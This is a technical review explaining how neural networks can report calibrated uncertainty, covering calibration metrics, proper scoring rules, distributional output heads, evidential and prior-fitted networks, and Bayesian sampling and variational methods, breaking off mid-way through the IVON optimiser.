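# Calibrated confidence from neural networks: probabilistic and Bayesian methods, their uses and their costs

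## What it means for a network's confidence to be calibrated

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network then takes a new input and returns an answer, which may be a class ("malignant"), a number (a house price, or a chess program's estimate of who is winning), or a passage of text. This is a point output, meaning a single answer without a statement of how uncertain it is. The weights are also a point output, because ordinary training produces just one set of them even though many others would have fitted the examples about as well.

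Research on uncertainty quantification tries to make models report how uncertain they are. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a model that is 95% confident in a wrong class gives false assurance, whereas one that reports high uncertainty lets a person step in before anyone acts on the answer.

The last step of a classifier usually turns its raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers form a predictive distribution, which gives the probability of every possible outcome for that input. The highest probability serves as the network's confidence in its answer. The calculation does not ensure that this confidence matches how often the network is right, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that it tends to be too high in modern networks.

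### What a language model's probabilities leave out

At every step, a large language model outputs a predictive distribution over the next token, a word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, where a single letter is the whole response, that distribution is close to the model's confidence in each answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, note that base models, which have had only their initial training on text, usually give next-token probabilities that match observed frequencies.

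Confidence is harder to measure for open-ended answers because a model can word the same answer in several ways. A model asked for the capital of France might produce "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Multiplying the token probabilities in one of these answers gives the probability of that exact wording. If the three wordings have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, the model's total probability for Paris is 0.9. To estimate this total, Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers to the same question, use a second language model to reduce each to a short standard form, and take the share of samples in the largest group of matching answers.

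Even then, 0.9 is the probability that the model will answer "Paris", not the probability that Paris is correct. The two agree only if the model is calibrated at the level of meaning. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, base models were reliably calibrated in this way when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models further trained to follow instructions were not, and neither were models that reasoned step by step before answering.

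The other omission is uncertainty about the weights. Every probability above comes from one setting of the weights, and another setting that fits the training data equally well might give 0.6. Hauberg says in *Bayesian deep learning*, a lecture from August 2026, that in general a network's single best set of weights can usefully describe the noise in the data but can't show when to distrust the prediction.

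### Calibration and the expected calibration error

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. Written out, a network is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p.

If a network's confidence is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. This can be checked only over many answers. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, trace the idea to weather forecasting and cite the UK Met Office's explanation that a dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong, but that it should rain on about 80% of the days with that forecast. They also reprint 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Of the 15 that put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%, 8 (53%) were followed by rain, so those forecasts were a little low.

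With more than two classes, "calibration" can refer to a stronger or a weaker requirement. If a classifier gives an iris a 70% chance of being *setosa*, 10% *versicolor* and 20% *virginica*, full calibration requires that flowers with this forecast turn out to be the three species in those proportions. Confidence calibration, which Guo and colleagues measure, requires only that the top class be right 70% of the time; the remaining 30% could be split in any way between the other two species. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that later authors do not always notice how much weaker this requirement is.

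Calibrated probabilities turn decisions into simple arithmetic. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the best policy is to raise the alarm only when the event's probability is above 4/(4+1) = 0.8. If that ratio changes, the same formula gives the new threshold. With uncalibrated scores, someone has to find each new threshold by experiment.

A finite test set cannot check the definition at every value of p, so the usual measure groups answers of similar confidence into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

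ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Here is the calculation for 100 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 18 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.08. This network is overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.76 against an accuracy of 0.68. You can't tell the direction of the error from the ECE alone, because it takes absolute values. Its size also depends on the choice of bins.

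A more basic limit is that a low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidences. The network above got 68 of 100 answers right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.68, its ECE would be zero and its confidences perfectly calibrated, but they would be useless for deciding which answers to check because they would all be the same.

In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated an ideal forecaster and a climatological forecaster, the meteorologists' term for someone who always states the historical average. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number to represent the current state of the atmosphere, then drew an outcome from a bell curve centred on that number. The ideal forecaster saw the state and issued exactly that bell curve. The climatological forecaster ignored the state and issued the same wider curve every time.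 Both passed a standard calibration check, which tests whether outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that a good forecast should be as sharp, or concentrated, as possible subject to being calibrated.

### Scores that reward the true probability

One way to get both properties into a single number is to score each forecast against what happened. For a yes-or-no event, let p be the stated probability and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared error (p − y)², averaged over forecasts, and lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to write down something other than what they believed. His version does the job. If the true probability is q, the expected loss from stating p is

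q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, and the squared term is zero only at p = q. So the forecaster does best, on average, by stating the true probability.

Statisticians call a score with this property proper, and strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. Some plausible scores are not proper. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecaster who reports 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while one who claims certainty scores 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, single out this linear score as improper despite its intuitive appeal. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) observes that it depends only on which side of one half the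 probability falls, so 0.51 and 0.99 receive the same score.

The log score is the other standard choice. As a loss, it is −ln of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. (Gneiting and Raftery write scores as rewards to maximise, but most recent work treats them as losses to minimise, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).) Its sum over a data set is the negative log likelihood, also called cross-entropy, which training reduces in most classifiers and language models. The log score is also strictly proper, which gives some reason to expect training to produce calibrated models. If a model puts 70% on its preferred answers and is right on only 60% of them, lowering those probabilities would reduce the loss, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the training of base models should already have made such an easy improvement.

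The Brier and log scores penalize confident mistakes differently. Assigning a probability of 0.99 to something false gives a Brier loss of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. Raising the probability to 0.9999 increases the Brier loss only to just under 1, but doubles the log loss to 9.2. Gneiting and Raftery explain the difference by treating a proper score as a weighted average of the losses a user would suffer at every possible threshold for acting. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. Someone who will act on very small probabilities of disaster therefore has reason to prefer the log score.

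Either score shows the weakness of always forecasting the base rate. In Brier's example, it rained on three days out of ten, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19, against 0.42 for a constant 30% chance of rain. (He added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2, double the one above.) The gap is smaller for the 100 answers in the table. The network's Brier score is 0.210, while a constant confidence of 0.68 scores 0.218, slightly worse, even though its ECE is zero and the network's is 0.08.

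To see where those numbers come from, one can split the score into three parts, as *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) sets out:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, here 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each bin departs from the overall 0.68, and is 0.0156. Reliability is the squared calibration gap averaged over answers, and is 0.008. The score is therefore 0.2176 − 0.0156 + 0.008 = 0.210. For the base-rate forecaster, the reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so its score is 0.2176. Correcting the network's confidences to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 would remove the reliability term and lower the score modestly, to 0.202. Reducing it further would require confidences that better separate right answers from wrong ones.

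### Noise, missing knowledge and the posterior

A calibrated probability of 0.5 can arise for different reasons. The outcome may be as random as a coin toss, which is called noise (or aleatoric) uncertainty. Or the training examples may not be enough to determine which model is right, which is called knowledge (or epistemic) uncertainty. Collecting more data helps only in the second case.

Bayesian statistics represents knowledge uncertainty as a probability distribution over the weights. It starts from a prior p(w), which describes how plausible each setting w is before any data arrive. Bayes' theorem then reweights each setting by how well it explains the training data D:

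p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The result is the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights after seeing the training data. To predict an outcome y for a new input x, a Bayesian takes the predictions of all the settings and averages them in proportion to their posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This is the Bayesian model average. Suppose a network had only three possible weight settings, all equally likely under the prior, and the likelihoods of the data under them were in the ratio 5:3:2. Their posterior probabilities would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If they gave the probability of a tumour on a new scan as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, ordinary training would keep the best-fitting setting and report 0.9, while the Bayesian average would be 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.67. In the terms of the thesis chapter *The Language of Uncertainty*, ordinary training corresponds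 to an approximate posterior with all its mass on one point. For a real network nobody can compute the integral exactly, so practical methods approximate it with a limited number of weight settings.

An ensemble is one such approximation, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. It also lets us separate the two kinds of uncertainty, using entropy. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is zero when the outcome is certain and highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms).

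Two ensembles can reach the same average prediction of 0.5 in different ways. In one, every member outputs 0.5. In the other, half the members output 0.95 and half output 0.05.

| | All members at 0.5 | Half at 0.95, half at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average prediction (total) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy of the members (noise) | 0.693 | 0.199 |
| Difference (knowledge) | 0 | 0.495 |

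A user who saw only the average could not tell these ensembles apart. The difference in the bottom row, which information theorists call mutual information, measures how much the members disagree. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) interprets it as how much learning the true parameters would reduce uncertainty about the answer. In the split ensemble, finding out which half was right would cut the entropy from 0.693 to 0.199. When all the members output 0.5, finding out which one was right would leave the entropy at 0.693.

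The split is less objective than it looks in the table. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as noise or as missing knowledge depending on the class of models and the input features. For example, rain that appears random given only temperature readings may be largely predictable when the network also has air pressure readings.

Mutual information is also an imperfect measure of ignorance. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that the entropy-based quantities behave inconsistently enough to cast doubt on their use, and one of its objections is easy to reproduce. If the members of an ensemble are spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1, which is a natural picture of knowing nothing, the mutual information is only 0.193, well below the 0.495 of the split ensemble. *An Isotropic Approach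 to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers the variance of the members' predictions on the grounds that it avoids such failures. It does not obviously avoid this one, since the variance is 0.083 for the even spread and 0.203 for the split. Both measures track disagreement between members, and strong disagreement is only one form of ignorance.

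## Building a network that outputs a distribution

A classifier already outputs a predictive distribution, but a network that predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, normally outputs a single number. Ordinary training minimises the squared error (y − μ)², where μ is the prediction and y is the outcome. This error is smallest on average when the network predicts the average outcome. But an average of 15 degrees doesn't show whether the outcomes lie between 14 and 16 or between 5 and 25. The simplest remedy is to add outputs to the last layer, so that together they describe a distribution, and to train them with a proper score. The rest of the network can stay the same, and a prediction still takes one forward pass (one run of the input through the network).

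### A mean and a variance

In 1994 Nix and Weigend gave a network two outputs, the mean μ and the variance σ² of a bell curve, both of which depend on the input. The loss is the log score, with the height of the curve at y in place of a probability. Leaving out a constant, that is

loss = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

A larger variance reduces the second term, which penalizes the error, but increases the first. For a given error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so training moves the variance output toward the typical squared error for similar inputs.

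Training with this Gaussian loss can leave a network with large errors that it could have reduced. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to the loss's gradient, which determines how training adjusts each output. For the mean, the gradient is (μ − y)/σ². Suppose the network makes errors of 0.01 in one region and 1 in another, and its σ matches the error in both. The gradient's size is then 0.01/0.0001 = 100 in the first region and 1 in the second. Under squared error, the sizes would be 0.01 and 1. Training with the Gaussian loss therefore concentrates on improving predictions that are already accurate and treats the remaining errors as noise. In one test, where the target was a sine wave with almost no noise, the network still had not fitted it after 10 million updates, whereas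 with squared error it needed 100,000.

Their repair multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β) and treats that factor as a fixed number. At β = 0 the loss is unchanged, and at β = 1 the mean trains as it would under squared error. They found that β = 0.5 generally gave the best trade-off. The best setting depends on whether the high-variance points really are noisy. In one data set about moving objects, the points that the original loss had ignored were the most important ones to get right. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same problem on a wide variety of tasks, where the means from such networks can be significantly less accurate than those from an equally expressive network that predicts only the mean.

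The predicted variance can also go wrong, through what *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) calls variance overfitting. A large network can fit every training point exactly. Once the error is zero, the loss falls without limit as σ² shrinks toward zero, so the network learns to predict almost no variance.

### Several peaks

A bell curve has only one peak, so it fits data with two separate clusters poorly. Suppose a network learns to steer from drivers who pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. Their steering angles cluster around −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each cluster. The best-fitting single bell curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so its most likely steering angle takes the car into the obstacle.

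Bishop's mixture density network (1994) outputs several bell curves and a weight πₖ for each, with the weights adding up to one. The loss is again the log score:

loss = −ln Σₖ πₖ N(y; μₖ, σₖ²)

where N is the height of curve k at y. For the drivers, two equally weighted curves reach an average loss of −0.19, against 1.42 for the single curve. (Log losses can be negative here because a narrow curve can be taller than one.) With enough components, a mixture can approximate almost any distribution.

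This flexibility makes the overfitting worse. If one component passes exactly through some of the training points, its width can shrink towards zero and drive the loss towards minus infinity, while the other components keep the loss on the remaining points finite. Setting a minimum variance prevents this. The user also has to choose the number of components, and several of them may coincide after training, leaving the distribution with a single peak again.

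### Quantiles and the pinball loss

Quantile regression avoids choosing a shape. The network outputs a value q that the outcome should fall below with a chosen probability τ. If τ is 0.9, for instance, then 90% of outcomes should be lower than q. The pinball loss trains it by charging different rates for guessing too low and too high:

loss = τ (y − q) if y ≥ q
loss = (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

Raising q slightly increases the loss by 1 − τ per unit when the outcome is below q and reduces it by τ per unit when the outcome is above q. The expected increase and decrease are equal when the probability of an outcome below q is τ.

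Suppose a journey is equally likely to last 20, 22, 25, 30 or 60 minutes, and τ is 0.75. Each minute of underestimate adds 0.75 to the loss, and each minute of overestimate adds 0.25.

| Prediction q | Total minutes too low | Total minutes too high | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 8 | (30 + 2)/5 = 6.40 |
| 30 | 30 | 23 | (22.5 + 5.75)/5 = 5.65 |
| 40 | 20 | 63 | (15 + 15.75)/5 = 6.15 |

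The best answer is 30. It would still be 30 if the longest journey took 600 minutes, although the mean would rise from 31 to 139.

A network can learn many quantiles at once by minimizing the sum of their losses. If each quantile has a separate output, the predicted 90% quantile for an unusual input may fall below the predicted 50% quantile, which can't happen in a real distribution. The network can avoid this by outputting the gaps between quantiles, with each gap forced to be positive. The tails are harder to fix, because the quantiles don't describe the distribution beyond the outermost one, and only one training example in a hundred lies above the true 99% quantile, so there is little data for estimating it. On new data, the range between the predicted 5% and 95% quantiles may also contain fewer than 90% of outcomes, and guaranteeing coverage requires a separate correction after training.

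### Probabilities over bins

The fourth option turns the prediction of a number into classification. The designer fixes a range, divides it into bins, and has the network output a probability for each bin. The loss is the usual cross-entropy,

loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln p̂ᵢ

where p̂ᵢ is the network's probability for bin i and pᵢ is the target probability. The average of the bin centres, weighted by p̂ᵢ, gives a point output when one is needed. The histogram can have any number of peaks, but it can't show detail finer than a bin or put any probability outside the range.

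This design is common in reinforcement learning, where a value network estimates how much reward an agent will collect from its current position. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of making the targets. The two-hot method splits the probability between the two bins nearest the target number, so a target of 0.6 puts 0.8 on the bin at 0.5 and 0.2 on the bin at 1. HL-Gauss centers a small bell curve on the target number and gives each bin the area under the curve within that bin. C51, from Bellemare and colleagues' 2017 work on distributional reinforcement learning, takes the network's histogram for the next position, scales it by the discount factor, shifts it by the reward just received, and uses the result as the target.

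Only C51 is designed to learn the distribution of future rewards. If a position leads to a win (1) or a loss (0) with equal probability, C51's histogram should have a peak at each end. HL-Gauss with a target of 0.5, the position's expected value, produces one peak in the middle, whose width the designer chose. (If the targets are final results instead of estimated values, HL-Gauss also learns two peaks.) So a value network's histogram doesn't necessarily represent uncertainty about the outcome.

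HL-Gauss nevertheless did best in Farebrother and colleagues' experiments, beating squared error, two-hot targets and C51 across 60 Atari games. In chess, a 270-million-parameter network trained on the Stockfish engine's evaluations solved puzzles without search almost as well as AlphaZero did with 400 search simulations per move. When the researchers kept the bins but went back to squared error, the gains vanished, so most of the benefit comes from the cross-entropy loss. These results are good evidence that binned outputs train better, but they measure how well the agents act, not whether the probabilities are calibrated.

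### Evidential networks

All four designs model noise uncertainty, which is how much outcomes vary for a given input. They also output a distribution for an input unlike anything in the training data, but its width need not reflect how unfamiliar the input is. Evidential networks are meant to capture knowledge uncertainty as well, using one network and one forward pass, by outputting the parameters of a distribution over distributions.

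For K classes, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each class. Adding one gives the parameters αₖ = eₖ + 1 of a Dirichlet distribution over the possible sets of class probabilities. If S is the sum of the αₖ, the predicted probability of class k is αₖ/S and the knowledge uncertainty is K/S. With two classes, evidence of (0, 0) gives each class a probability of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 1, as for a coin nobody has tossed. Evidence of (49, 49) gives the same probabilities with an uncertainty of 0.02, as for a coin that came up heads in 49 of 98 tosses.

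A common loss averages the log loss over the Dirichlet and adds a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from the flat Dirichlet, in which every αₖ is 1. The penalty should keep the evidence low where the data do not support more. According to *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), one side effect is that the gradient vanishes for training examples to which the network assigns zero evidence, so the network cannot learn from them.

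*Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to predicting numbers. Its network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β. The prediction is γ, the noise variance is β/(α − 1), and the knowledge uncertainty is that variance divided by ν. The loss is the log score of the resulting distribution plus λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), which penalises evidence in proportion to the error. On nine benchmarks, the method matched or beat both a five-network ensemble and repeated sampling from one network on the log score, in about a quarter to a third of the time.

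The main criticism is that the evidence does not count anything. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what a perfectly trained classifier of this kind would output. For each training example, the loss pulls the Dirichlet towards the flat one plus 1/λ units of evidence for the observed label. Averaged over the labels that an input can have, the target becomes

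αₖ = 1 + (1/λ) × P(class k | x)

The class probabilities add up to one, so S = K + 1/λ for every input and any size of training set. With ten classes, the uncertainty is 10/110 = 0.09 when λ = 0.01 and 10/20 = 0.5 when λ = 0.1. In a true Bayesian update, n observations of the same input would give S = K + n, and the uncertainty would shrink towards zero as n grew. Here the penalty weight in effect replaces the real sample size n with an invented one, 1/λ.

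Shen and colleagues confirmed this by training networks on increasingly large data sets. Test accuracy rose while the reported knowledge uncertainty stayed almost constant. (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman had reached a similar conclusion in 2022, but Shen and colleagues consider their proof mistaken.) Shen's group suggests treating evidential networks as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, a task they can do well without measuring knowledge uncertainty.

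*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) identified a related flaw in the regression version. For a fixed α, the log score depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν. With α = 2, the settings ν = 1, β = 1 and ν = 0.1, β = 0.182 give identical predictive distributions, but the first attributes a variance of 1 to noise and 1 to missing knowledge, while the second attributes 0.18 and 1.82. The data cannot favour either split. In practice, the split depends on how fast the error fell during training, because large early errors push ν down. Regions without data do end up with high knowledge uncertainty, but only relative changes in its value are meaningful. On synthetic data whose noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere, the network's noise estimate peaked at about 0.7.

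Defenders concede much of this. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) accept that the uncertainty doesn't vanish with infinite data, but argue that it was never uncertainty about the weights. They call it distributional uncertainty, meaning the spread of plausible class probabilities once the weights are fixed. They show that K/S rises and falls with mutual information and variance on clean and corrupted images, while an ensemble's knowledge uncertainty follows a different pattern. The agreement is weak evidence, since all three quantities are computed from the same Dirichlet and their formulas make them shrink together as S grows. The stronger evidence is that their version separates familiar from unfamiliar images about as well as earlier evidential methods, or better.

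A more modest defence is that the number is a useful heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from clicks, accepts the proofs against evidential learning but still uses it, with early stopping and a term that rewards spreading belief over several explanations. The heuristic seems reasonable for ranking inputs by how unfamiliar they are, but this defence gives no reason to trust the size of the number.

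Proposed fixes make the uncertainty depend on the sample size again. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi, 2026) replaces the fixed 1/λ with the number of training examples multiplied by an estimate of how densely they lie around the input, so the uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate nearby. This method depends on a good density estimate, and Shen and colleagues found that earlier density-based versions can perform poorly on inputs of even moderate dimension. They instead train many networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to imitate the spread of those networks' predictions. Prediction still takes little computation, but training again takes the extra computation needed to handle uncertainty about the weights.

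### Prior-fitted networks

A prior-fitted network learns to do the Bayesian calculation itself. The best-known example is TabPFN, a transformer (the architecture behind language models) for tables of data. Its developers train it as follows:

1. A program draws a random process for generating data from a prior, a broad distribution over such processes. TabPFN's are mostly random networks of cause and effect between columns.
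2. The process generates a small table, and the program hides the answers in some of its rows.
3. The transformer reads the whole table and outputs a predictive distribution for each hidden answer.
4. The log loss scores those predictions, the weights change slightly, and the cycle begins again with a new process.

After training, the transformer's weights stay fixed. A user gives it a real table with known answers, along with the rows to predict, and it returns a distribution for each row's answer.

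The result approximates a Bayesian prediction because the log score is strictly proper. The network's input doesn't include which process made a table, so the network gets the best expected score by averaging over all the processes that could have made it, weighted by how probable each one is given the table. For example, suppose every training table records tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Among tables that show three heads in three tosses, the next toss is heads 80% of the time, as Bayes' theorem predicts. A network trained on enough such tables will output 0.8 without computing a posterior. After 300 heads in 300 tosses, it should output 0.997. Its confidence responds to the amount of data, unlike the evidence of an evidential network. However, it still returns a single distribution, which doesn't separate noise from missing knowledge.

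The work has moved to three other places. The developer has to do one long training run. Someone has to write a prior that resembles the tables people actually have. And to make a prediction, the transformer has to read the user's whole training set, which takes computation that grows partly with the square of the number of rows. Storing the intermediate results avoids rereading the table for every new prediction, but Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developer's report on the latest version, puts the storage at about 7 gigabytes per pass for a million rows, and the system normally averages several passes over differently transformed copies of the table. For users who need faster answers, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) introduced a tool that converts the fitted model into a small network or a set of decision trees.

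The first TabPFN handled 1,000 rows. Prior Labs has shown leading results for TabPFN-3, from May 2026, on tables of up to a million rows with 200 columns, 100,000 rows with 2,000 columns, or 1,000 rows with 20,000 columns. Larger tables may also work, but the model handles at most 160 classes. Prior Labs reports that one forward pass beats every other model on TabArena, a standard benchmark for tables, including tuned and combined models. It also reports beating gradient-boosted trees, the long-standing default for such data, even when the trees were tuned for eight hours.

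Other researchers' results are more mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scores higher than the tree method XGBoost on small medical data sets for diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885). XGBoost scores higher on two large collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.819 against 0.792) and eICU (0.792 against 0.759). A mismatch between the prior and hospital data would explain this gap, but so would other things. The predictions are Bayesian only relative to the synthetic prior, and calibration is not guaranteed on tables that are improbable under that prior. Prior Labs supplies an optional correction that rescales the probabilities after training.

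The same thing would be very useful for open-ended text, but nobody has a suitable prior to sample from. A short program can generate millions of tables, each with its own causes and correct answers. The equivalent for text would have to generate worlds with different facts, and then the documents that people in those worlds would write, including their mistakes. Only then could a network learn how confident to be about a factual question, given a body of text. The available text comes from a single world, with only one history of France, for example, and most of it has no labels showing which statements are correct.

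A language model's next-token probabilities resemble a Bayesian prediction in one respect, because they average over the kinds of document that could have begun with the same text. But the implicit prior is over what people write rather than what is true. Another obstacle is that a question in plain language has no fixed list of possible answers, whereas TabPFN-3 spreads its probability over at most 160 classes or along a number line.

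## Averaging over many plausible sets of weights

The networks described so far make their predictions from one set of weights. The Bayesian model average is an integral over every possible set, which is far too large to compute exactly for a real network. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has about 272,000 weights, and trying only two values for each would mean 2^272,000 combinations, a number with about 82,000 digits. The posterior can't be computed exactly either, because p(D), the denominator in Bayes' theorem, is also an integral over all the weights.

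The usual way round this is to draw S sets of weights from the posterior and average their predictions:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, wₛ)

The error of this average depends on how much the predictions vary and how many draws are taken, not on how many weights the network has. If the predicted probability of a tumour has a standard deviation of 0.3 across the posterior, the average of 30 independent draws has a standard error of 0.3/√30 ≈ 0.055. Getting the draws is the hard part, and each one adds a forward pass to every prediction.

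### Sampling with a moving particle

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) takes its procedure from physics. It treats a set of weights w as the position of a particle, and uses the function

f(w) = ln p(D | w) + ln p(w)

which equals the log of the posterior apart from a constant. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Give the particle a random momentum m, with one component for each weight.
2. Simulate its movement in many small steps of size Δ. Each step adds (Δ/2)∇f(w) to the momentum, adds Δm to the weights, and then adds (Δ/2)∇f(w) to the momentum again, with the gradient taken at the new weights.
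3. Compare the energy, −f(w) + ½‖m‖², before and after the movement. If it has not risen, keep the new weights. If it has risen by r, keep them with probability e^(−r), and otherwise go back to the old ones.
4. Record the current weights as a sample.

Exact movement would leave the energy unchanged, so the third step only corrects the error from moving in finite steps. If the walk goes on long enough, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The procedure uses only the slope of f and differences between its values, so it doesn't need the unknown p(D).

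The second step takes the most computation because every small step within it needs a gradient over the whole training set, which is about as much work as an epoch (one pass through the data) of ordinary training. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, took 70,248 small steps for each sample from a ResNet-20. Larger steps would have required less computation, but when they made the steps 50 times larger, the average chance of accepting the new weights fell from 72% to 12.5%.

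Stochastic-gradient sampling is much cheaper. It estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples and leaves out the accept-or-reject step. The simplest version, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), uses the update

w ← w + (ε/2) ĝ + √ε z

where ĝ is the estimated gradient of f and z is fresh random noise. Without the noise, this would be ordinary training. With it, the weights keep getting knocked off the peak, and their wandering approximates the posterior if the steps are small. For a single weight whose posterior is a bell curve with variance 1, the samples settle at a variance of 1/(1 − ε/4). That is 1.01 for ε = 0.04, but 1.14 for ε = 0.5. The randomness of the batches adds a further error.

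In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) reduced these errors by shrinking the step size and raising it again in cycles. They kept one set of weights at the end of each cycle, when the steps were smallest, which gave them 27 sets from a run of 1,500 epochs. In both kinds of sampling, the walk may never reach some parts of the posterior.

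### A mean and a spread for every weight

Variational inference approximates the posterior by optimisation. The designer chooses a simple family of distributions over the weights, and training searches for the member q(w) closest to the posterior. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, which gives each weight its own normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the program stores two numbers per weight instead of one.

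Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln q(w) − ln p(w | D) over draws from q. Computing it directly would require p(D), but an identity avoids this:

ln p(D) = ELBO + KL(q ‖ posterior)

ELBO = E_q[ln p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The left side is the same for every q, so raising the ELBO must bring q closer to the posterior. ELBO stands for evidence lower bound. Statisticians call p(D) the evidence, and the ELBO never exceeds ln p(D) because a KL divergence is never negative. The ELBO's first term rewards weights that explain the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) points out that if the prior is a bell curve around zero, the penalty acts on the means like weight decay, the common practice of pulling weights towards zero during training.

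Gradient descent on μ and σ has to pass through a random draw, which has no gradient of its own. The reparameterisation trick solves this by writing the drawn weight as

w = μ + σε

where ε comes from a standard bell curve. Suppose μ is 0.5, σ is 0.1 and the draw is ε = −1.2, so that w = 0.38. If the gradient of the loss with respect to w is 2 at that point, it is also 2 for μ, and 2 × (−1.2) = −2.4 for σ. The program adds the gradients of the KL penalty and updates both numbers.

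Training takes one run. For a prediction, the user draws several sets of weights from q, runs the network once with each, and averages the results.

The independent bell curves cover only one peak of the posterior and ignore correlations between weights. Suppose two weights each have a posterior standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The data then constrain their difference fairly well but their sum only weakly. The closest pair of independent bell curves has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31 for each weight. For an output that depends on the sum, the method would therefore give a standard deviation of 0.44 when the true value is 1.97.

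### IVON

For years, variational training was slow, unstable or inaccurate on large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* with an optimiser called Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON). It also fits an independent bell curve to each weight, but it gets the curve's standard deviation, σ, from the curvature of the loss. Where the loss rises steeply on both sides of the mean, the data constrain the weight tightly, so σ should be small.

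Measuring curvature usually takes extra computation, which IVON avoids by reusing the gradient from ordinary training. At each step it draws weights θ from the current bell curves, computes the gradient ĝ there, and estimates the curvature as

ĥ = ĝ × (θ − μ)/σ²

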